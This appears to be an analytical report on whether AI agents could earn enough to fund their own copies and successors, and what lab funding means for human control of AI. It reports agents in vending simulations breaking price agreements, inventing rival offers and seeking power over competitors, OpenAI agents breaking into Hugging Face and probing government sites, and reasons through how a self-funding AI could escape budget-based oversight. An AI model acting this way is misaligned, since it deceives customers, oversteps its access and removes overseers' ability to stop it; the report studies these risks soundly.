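Failures greatly affect the cost of programming work. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists the average cost of a full attempt at 30 Android tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest setting solved 40 percent (12 tasks) for $1,575 in November, and GPT-6 Astra solved 28 percent (about 8.4 tasks) for $376 in September.

| Model | Cost per task attempted | Cost per task solved |
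|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $52 | $131 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $13 | $45 |

Sonnet 5.5 solved 3.6 more tasks than the other model but cost $1,200 more, or about $333 per additional task. A business paid $200 per solved task would therefore make more money with the less successful model. The uncertainty ranges for the two success rates overlap, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in ability.

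Other tests show the same variation. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 tasks from professional work, Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro each passed 43.4 percent of the tasks, but Opus 5.5 produced about 2.5 times as much output. The model with the best score may not be the one that earns the most after compute costs.

An agent that accepts only the jobs it does well, such as simple data visualisations, could plausibly pass the first test already if a person finds the clients and checks the work. The public evidence does not show that an agent could do so alone. An AI system might also earn money unlawfully, but it would risk losing the money and the accounts it depended on.

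### From one copy to a $1 billion training run

A system that passes the first test may still be far from able to pay for a successor. Suppose each copy makes a profit of $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. One thousand copies would need about 27 years to earn the $1 billion for a training run, and 100,000 copies would need 100 days.

The system could shorten the wait by spending its first profits on more copies. If each new copy needs its own rented H100 at $2.74 an hour, with the first month paid in advance, it costs about $2,000, or 20 days of one copy's profit. If every copy saves for one new copy and customers are unlimited, the number of copies doubles every 20 days, and one copy becomes 27,400 in about ten months. If each new copy instead needs $50,000 up front, about what the invented neocloud Yarrow paid per chip, the number doubles every 500 days and the same growth takes about 20 years.

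Renting therefore makes the second test look easy to pass, but the calculation assumes that thousands of new copies can all find customers who pay as well as the first copy's did, and that someone will rent them chips while far richer companies are waiting for capacity.

To pass the third test, an AI system must pay for more than the final training run. If that run takes a tenth of research spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort costs $10 billion, or about 274,000 copy-years of profit. The figure is similar for Anthropic, which spent at least $5.9 billion on research and training compute in the first half of 2026. Matching that rate for a full year would take the profits of more than 320,000 copies.

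Frontier training runs also become more expensive while the copies save. If their cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the next run would cost $2.4 billion by the time 27,400 copies had saved $1 billion. But a successor only has to be more capable than the system that pays for it, so it could still be behind the frontier. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and compute per dollar improves 1.49-fold, repeating a $1 billion run a year later would cost about $220 million, which 6,100 copies could save in a year. Customers may not pay much for such a model if a better one is already on sale.

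Improving the software around an existing model would cost even less. An agent might become more useful by spending a few thousand dollars to improve its own notes, tools or checking procedure. Whether the improved agent counts as a successor depends partly on the definition, but the improvement could raise the profit per copy and make the more expensive steps affordable sooner.

### How copies would cut one another's profits

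Every copy of a model can do the same work, so a customer has no reason to pay one copy more than another. As their number grows, the copies have to lower their prices or accept less valuable work. Suppose 10,000 copies each earn $200 a day and cost $100 to run, and that the price halves whenever the number of copies quadruples:

daily price = $200 × (number of copies ÷ 10,000)^(−1/2)

| Copies | Daily price | Daily profit per copy | Total profit a year | Time to earn $1 billion |
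|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | $365 million | 2.7 years |
| 20,000 | $141 | $41 | $302 million | 3.3 years |
| 27,400 | $121 | $21 | $208 million | 4.8 years |
| 40,000 | $100 | $0 | $0 | Never |

The 27,400 copies earn about a fifth of the $1 billion expected for the year. In this example, a single owner of all the copies would stop at 10,000, because more would reduce total profit. But others who can rent the model will gain by adding copies until no profit is left. The second test therefore has to count how much a new copy reduces the other copies' earnings, as well as how much it earns itself.

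The result depends on demand. If the same number of customers would buy only twice as much work at half the price, profits would disappear at 20,000 copies instead of 40,000. If demand for the work grew fourfold, 40,000 copies could each make $100 a day. Cheaper compute would help only briefly, because rivals would get it too and cut their prices.

The company that sells access to the model can also raise its price and take much of the profit. A copy could protect some of its earnings with a good reputation or information that other copies lack, but customers would then no longer see it as identical to the others.

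Andon Labs has tested competition directly, though between different models. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. After subtracting the starting $500, Opus 5 made nearly 40 percent less profit than it had alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competition, but TechFeed lists that figure as the model's average when it ran the business alone.

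The agents tried to avoid a price war by fixing prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Copies of a single model might keep an agreement better because they would reason in similar ways. They would still have to keep out every competitor outside the agreement, and price-fixing is illegal in many countries.

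### Why a capable system might seek resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives a reason why an AI system that could afford to grow might try to. Omohundro argued that a system which chooses its actions to achieve a goal will usually find money, energy and computing power useful, whatever the goal is. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers. It may therefore seek resources without being told to, unless its designers prevent this.

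The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by combining two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make a system's aims modest or kind. The second, which he called instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and preserving one's present goals, help with a very wide range of final goals.

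The argument is about what would help a system that pursues a goal consistently over a long time, and it does not prove that developers will build one. A model that stops when a narrow task is done, or that strongly prioritizes staying within its instructions, has little use for extra money. A system also has a reason not to seek resources if doing so would lead people to shut it down. Even a system that seeks resources might not pay for the third test, because a more capable successor could have different goals.

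Experiments provide some support for the general idea. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control his prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulations by the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The model treated power over its competitors as a way to make money, though nobody had told it to gain that power.

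The model in Vending-Bench was told to make as much money as possible, so the results show how a model pursues resources when given that aim. They are much weaker evidence that a model with an unrelated task would start a business.

More capable models do not always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive or power-seeking behavior in Opus 4.8, although three earlier Anthropic models had shown both. Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels, and it earned less. Deceptive or power-seeking tactics returned in Fable 5, which suggests that training affects the tendency and that an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

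A company that chose its AI agents by profit would also tend to select ruthless ones. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. In its Arena competition, Opus 5 made up rival offers when negotiating with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. In a real market, lost customers and lawsuits would reduce the advantage, but they may come long after the sale.

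### Which obstacles weaken as capability rises

Bad business decisions are the obstacle that has weakened fastest. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks in about half a year, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. More capable agents should need rescue less often and waste less compute on failed work. However, competition may pass much of this gain to customers, because all agents using the same model improve at once.

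Unless the law gives AI systems ownership rights, a person or company has to own the bank account, sign the lease and answer for debts, however capable the system is. Luna could interview job applicants and apply for a loan, but Andon Labs remained the employer and the tenant. A more capable system might be better at persuading someone to sign for it, and people would have their own reasons to sign if the system made them money.

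Accounts held by people are a weaker barrier than they appear if the holders stop checking them. Luna could spend with its debit card without approval for each purchase, while the agent in Project Vend had to ask. Andon Labs can still cancel Luna's card. People may give an agent more freedom if it earns more than they expect, so the barrier could weaken as they come to trust the agent, as well as when the agent becomes more skilled. The account holder could also keep the profit, in which case the system would have earned enough to grow but could not decide how to spend the money.

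Chip supply remains a much harder limit. Even Anthropic could not obtain all the compute it wanted in mid-2026, so a system with $1 billion might not be able to rent enough chips for its training run. The few companies that can supply a large cluster would also want to know who would back the tenant throughout the contract. Better methods could let a capable system do more with the chips it already rents, but would not help it obtain tens of thousands more.

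Rivals with human backing may be the hardest obstacle, because they can use equally capable models and do not have to wait for profits. Anthropic's share sale raised about $93.5 billion, enough to run 2.6 million copies for a year at $100 a day each. A self-funding system could keep up only if it were much better than its rivals' systems at earning money or improving AI, and if it kept that lead while they copied its methods. A lead in AI research would matter more than a lead in running shops, because it would reduce how much money the system had to earn.

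## What funding means for human control of AI

People can stop an AI project that depends on their money by refusing to fund its next stage, without having to prove that the project is dangerous or wait for a court or regulator to act. But the refusal works only if nobody else funds the project, and only after it has spent the money it already has. At Anthropic, which has disclosed the most about its finances and voting rules, a few people inside the company have more of this power than its investors.

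### Who can refuse the next budget

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Mint reports that four of the seven can decide any ordinary question. Each founder can also sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing without losing their say. Four people could therefore outvote every other shareholder with little of their own money still in the company. They might accept a costly delay more readily, but they would also lose little money from a bad decision.

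The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A board majority can normally reject a budget or replace the chief executive, so on paper the trust is the main check on the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety.

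Other shareholders have little say. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the case. At the offer price, a tenth of all outstanding shares cost about $110 billion. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, so each might come close to the 10 percent threshold alone if its shares carry votes. Both sell compute to Anthropic and might not want to sue a customer.

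Investors can still refuse to buy new shares, but Anthropic has nearly $250 billion in cash after its share sale, so it may not need to sell more for years. Lenders have even less direct power over Anthropic because it has borrowed so little. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave depend more on lenders, who can limit the compute that Anthropic or OpenAI can rent later by refusing to finance a neocloud's data center.

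Cloud suppliers can decline to provide more capacity, but a supplier that also owns shares in its customer has strong reasons to keep that customer growing. If Amazon or Google refused Anthropic more compute on safety grounds, it could lose rent, resale fees and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic.

A government can have several kinds of power over an AI company at once. OpenAI's autumn funding round would include an option to lease compute in the United Arab Emirates. If OpenAI used it, the Emirati government could affect its work through permits, electricity and local law, even if the Emirati investors had no votes. The compute might give the Emirates more influence than the money, because the round's target of $20 billion is small compared with the more than $130 billion OpenAI already held.

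Governments can also make other funders' refusals ineffective. If investors stopped paying for frontier AI because they thought it unsafe, a government that wanted to win an AI race could pay instead.

### What a pause costs

A developer that pauses still has to pay rent on its chips. Sharma proposes that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including which compute bills continue and what happens to customers and to staff pay. He also wants companies to name in advance who can order a pause and who can override it, and to set penalties for ignoring a pause order.

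Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, or about $17.4 billion per 90 days. The table compares this with 90 days of revenue at October's pace, assuming other costs stay at a third of that revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Kind of pause | Revenue | Commitments | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 17.4 | 6.7 | -4.1 |
| Anthropic delays a new model and loses a fifth of its sales | 16.0 | 17.4 | 6.7 | -8.1 |
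| Anthropic withdraws all its models | 0 | 17.4 | 6.7 | -24.1 |

The delay costs an extra $4 billion and the full withdrawal an extra $20 billion. The loss of a fifth of sales is an assumption, but customers move quickly to new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. The withdrawal would cost somewhat less than the table shows, because the company would pay fewer fees to resellers and could let its short-term rentals lapse.

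Stopping only the training of new models is much cheaper at first. Anthropic could use the training chips to serve waiting customers and might even earn more for a few months. The loss would come later, if rivals released better models.

If Anthropic withdrew everything for a year, it would spend about $98 billion with no revenue. Its commitments average $117 billion a year over the following years, which raises the yearly cost to about $144 billion. Selling shares in November made a long pause more affordable, because Anthropic's cash would now last about two years instead of 15 months. Few customers would remain after two years, and staff whose pay depends on the share price would probably object much sooner.

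OpenAI could afford less. If payments on its roughly $750 billion of computing contracts were spread evenly over the four years from 2027, and it had no revenue, its cash at the end of September would cover about eight months of them. The payments will probably start smaller and grow, so the cash would last somewhat longer, but OpenAI also has other costs.

A pause across the industry would affect many more people. Neoclouds would still owe interest on their loans while their customers struggled to pay for the computing power they rent. AI stocks account for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. As a country invests more in AI, a long pause therefore becomes harder for its government to order, because it could reduce many people's savings and provoke opposition from AI companies.

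### The pauses and pledges of 2026

OpenAI did pause in 2026 despite these costs. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then put a two-week pause on training focused on preparing models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also stopped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

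Fixed payments did not prevent short pauses. But OpenAI kept selling its existing models and had enough cash for the year, so these pauses are weak evidence of what would happen in a longer one or at a company close to running out of money. The pauses also came from within the company, and no investor or lender forced them by refusing to pay.

OpenAI postponed its stock market listing for business reasons. It plans to list in 2027, after seeing how investors receive Anthropic, Yeni Şafak reports. Staying private spares OpenAI some of the pressure of a daily share price, but gives outsiders less information about what a pause would cost.

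Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
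2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. The second step needs government support, because some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult. Share prices of AI companies fell sharply after Amodei's call, so even a proposal to slow down cost investors money.

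Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The company explained that the call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. This makes the release consistent with the call, but it also means the call did not require Anthropic to give up any revenue that month.

#### Anthropic's position on acting alone

Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to less than the essay might suggest. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators without waiting for other companies but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. He also finds that its core business plan is to have AI systems help build better ones, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this.

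Amodei's pledge at the share sale sounds stronger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take as long as it needs to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure.

The two positions are compatible as long as Anthropic can reach that confidence about as quickly as its rivals. It can hold back a particular model it considers unsafe without also slowing down whenever the industry as a whole is moving too fast. But if its checks took a year longer than its rivals', the promise would require it to fall behind. The prospectus discloses this risk to investors, stating that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with less careful competitors.

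Anthropic has already weakened one such promise. In 2023, it committed to pause development if it could not keep its models safe. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company removed it in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that acting alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, but Tech Trenches does not claim that the money caused the change. Kaplan's reason would apply to any developer with a fast rival, however it was funded.

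Under the current policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the company's plans are safe enough. But Sharma notes that both the board and the trust must approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates similar risks. Competitive pressure is most likely to produce that argument, so the rule gives the trust a say when its oversight matters most.

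If one company paused alone, the effect would depend on how quickly others caught up. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap held, Anthropic could stop improving its models for about four months before a freely available model matched them. Catching up might take longer, because some trailing developers train on the leader's answers and would have less to learn from during a pause.

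A law could hold every domestic developer to the same limit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research, and pacing the frontier. Governments showed little support in September. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China. Until a law passes, pauses depend on the people who control each company. Bengio and colleagues note that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary.

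### Would scarce money make AI safer?

A shortage of money could slow the growth of AI capabilities without any agreement between companies or countries. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Estimates of the delay from a two-year freeze in spending growth range from less than two months to perhaps a year or two.

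A spending freeze could slow AI development too late to prevent serious harm. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents acting against human wishes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A freeze that started in January 2027 would have little effect on new models before 2029.

A shortage of money could hurt safety research. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that safety work is "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and that it has to divide limited funds between safety, compute and talented staff. The company used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety in a sample week in July. If a shortage of money halved research compute and safety kept the same share, safety work would lose half of its compute too, while the models already on sale remained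 just as capable. A company could protect safety work with fairly little compute, since even doubling it from July's level would take only about a sixteenth of the compute used for other research.

Customers will pay for some of this work. The entrepreneur Lucas Wyland Walter told Observer that companies using AI for important decisions need systems they can trust, which makes responsible development commercially valuable. Developers therefore have a reason to fund reliability work even when money is tight, but much less reason to study dangers that might appear only in future models, since today's customers would not notice if that work stopped.

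Scarce money would also leave fewer developers, because companies with weak credit would run out first. Two or three companies could agree to limit the pace of development more easily than ten, and each would have less fear that an unknown rival was about to overtake it. But those who control the remaining companies, such as their founders, would gain power over customers and governments that depended on their models and had no alternative.

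AI progress could speed up suddenly when funding recovers after a shortage. Suppose researchers spend two years finding methods that cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, but nobody can afford to try them in large training runs. Compute per dollar meanwhile improves 1.5-fold a year. If spending then triples at once, effective compute jumps about 61-fold (3² × 1.5² × 3), equal to about 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate of 11-fold a year. Developers and governments would have no intermediate models on which to practise safety measures.

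A real jump would probably be smaller. Developers with flat budgets would keep training models and would use most new methods as they found them, so only ideas that need very large runs would accumulate unused. New data centers also take years to build, which would spread the increase over time unless many chips were already idle. A ban on large training runs would leave more unused ideas than a shortage of money would.

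A planned slowdown is safer than a funding shock of the same length. Developers can keep paying for safety work during a planned slowdown and can decide in advance what they must achieve before speeding up again. In a funding shock, the most indebted companies stop first, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

### If an AI system paid for itself

If an AI system earned enough to pay for its own running and growth, people could no longer stop it by withholding money. In experiments so far, AI systems have relied on people or lost money. But even a modest self-funding system would continue unless someone intervened, whereas a project with outside funding ends unless someone approves the next payment.

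When a developer's revenue covers its compute, its board and founders can still refuse to spend the income on a larger model. If an AI system funds itself, it matters whether people own the income and let the system reinvest it, or the system owns the income itself.

| | Human owners let it reinvest | The system owns its income |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its spending | The owner, at any time and for any reason | A court or regulator, on legal grounds |
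| Who pays for harm it causes | Usually the owner | The system, up to the value of its assets |
| Why people might not stop it | The owner profits from leaving it alone | They must first prove a legal case |

Existing law allows the arrangement in the first column. A company could let a trading agent keep 90 percent of its profit to buy more compute and take the other 10 percent. If the agent made $1 million a month, the company would receive $100,000 a month for doing nothing, and would lose that income if it stopped the agent. The company might also dismiss the staff who used to check the agent's purchases. After a few years it would still have the legal right to intervene, but might not understand the business well enough to know when to do so.

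In both cases, people could still intervene through the system's bank accounts, its chips or the law. A bank can freeze the system's account, and if the system rents its chips one month in advance, it would then have to stop within about a month. The data center's owner can end the contract if the terms allow it, and a government can order the chips switched off. Each step requires someone with the authority and a reason to act, but the bank and the data center may be earning fees from the system. Stopping the system would require more cooperation if it owned its chips and held savings in several countries.

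### Property rights as a source of safety

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems some legal rights could protect people. They propose letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms.

Their argument starts with an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. People can shut it down or retrain it at will, and it has no lawful way to pursue what it wants. Each side then has reason to strike first, because it is better off attacking whatever the other side does. The following illustrative scores, with people's listed first, have the same structure:

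| | The AI system keeps the peace | The AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both sides attack and get a payoff of 1, although peace would have given each 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise from people to leave the system alone would not help much, because they could break it whenever that suited them.

Salib and Goldstein think that enforceable contracts would allow many small trades, so that each side has something to lose by attacking. If the choice repeats every year and an attack ends cooperation for good, the value of each option to one side is:

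lasting peace = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

one attack, then conflict = 4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Here d is how much that side values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Peace is the better choice if d is at least one-third. Ownership matters because a contract payment is worth little to a system if someone else can take the money. A system with property can also pay compensation and court fines.

This reasoning fails if one side can win permanently. A system that gained lasting control would score 4 every year, which is worth 4 ÷ (1 − d), more than peace is worth for any value of d. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade creates value while conflict destroys it, and that people may still have something to offer systems that are better than them at every task. Two parties can both gain by specialising even if one does everything better. But the gain has to exceed the cost of dealing with people, and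 it may not if AI systems become much faster and cheaper than human workers.

If AI systems could own property, people could also no longer limit them by controlling their budgets. A system could spend its income on more copies of itself or a successor, and people would need legal grounds to prevent it. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by granting narrower rights than Salib and Goldstein propose. For example, a system might be allowed to spend its money on anything except chips and AI research, with a limit on its total wealth. It would still have something to lose in a conflict but would be less able to grow. But narrower rights might also give a system less reason to keep the peace if it most wanted to grow.

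The case for giving AI systems rights is weaker while people can reliably stop them without doing so. It also depends on a system having fairly stable goals and on courts being able to tell which copies of it own what. Granting rights early would give up some control for a benefit that might never be needed. But if people waited until a system could resist them, it would have less reason to trust their offer of rights.

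### Losing influence without a conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system attacking them or breaking a law. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can fill more of these roles, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves.

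Competition could drive the change even if nobody wanted it. A company that kept people involved in every decision might lose to one that let AI systems decide, and countries might face similar pressure. Losses of human control can also reinforce one another. As wages shrink, a government raises more of its tax from AI companies, which gives it more reason to listen to them than to voters when it writes the rules for AI.

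Anthropic's staff illustrate the first stage. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that revenue per employee reached $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million. Engineers who objected to a launch could once have delayed it by refusing to work. Their refusal matters less as Claude does more of the work, although the few people who understand how to supervise it may become harder to replace. Employees who own shares would still have their votes.

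One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people do not need to work to have influence. Retired people vote and own shares, and a government could give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Norway has stayed democratic while oil has supplied much of the state's income. Supporters of the disempowerment argument can answer that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and that it still needs its people's labour. No country has yet tested whether voting and property rights survive when almost nobody's work is needed.

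Another reply is that people would notice the change and use AI systems to resist it. A trustworthy AI adviser could explain a complicated budget to a voter or help thousands of small shareholders act together. This would help most if people's advisers were loyal to them and about as capable as those used by large companies. Even then, each company might agree that everyone should slow down but refuse to go first, which is the position in Anthropic's prospectus.

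Kulveit and colleagues' argument also exposes a weakness in Salib and Goldstein's plan. Contracts and property might keep the peace between people and AI systems while the systems slowly came to own most of the economy through lawful trade. Taxing or limiting AI-owned wealth could slow this, but people would have to pass and enforce the law while governments still depended on them.
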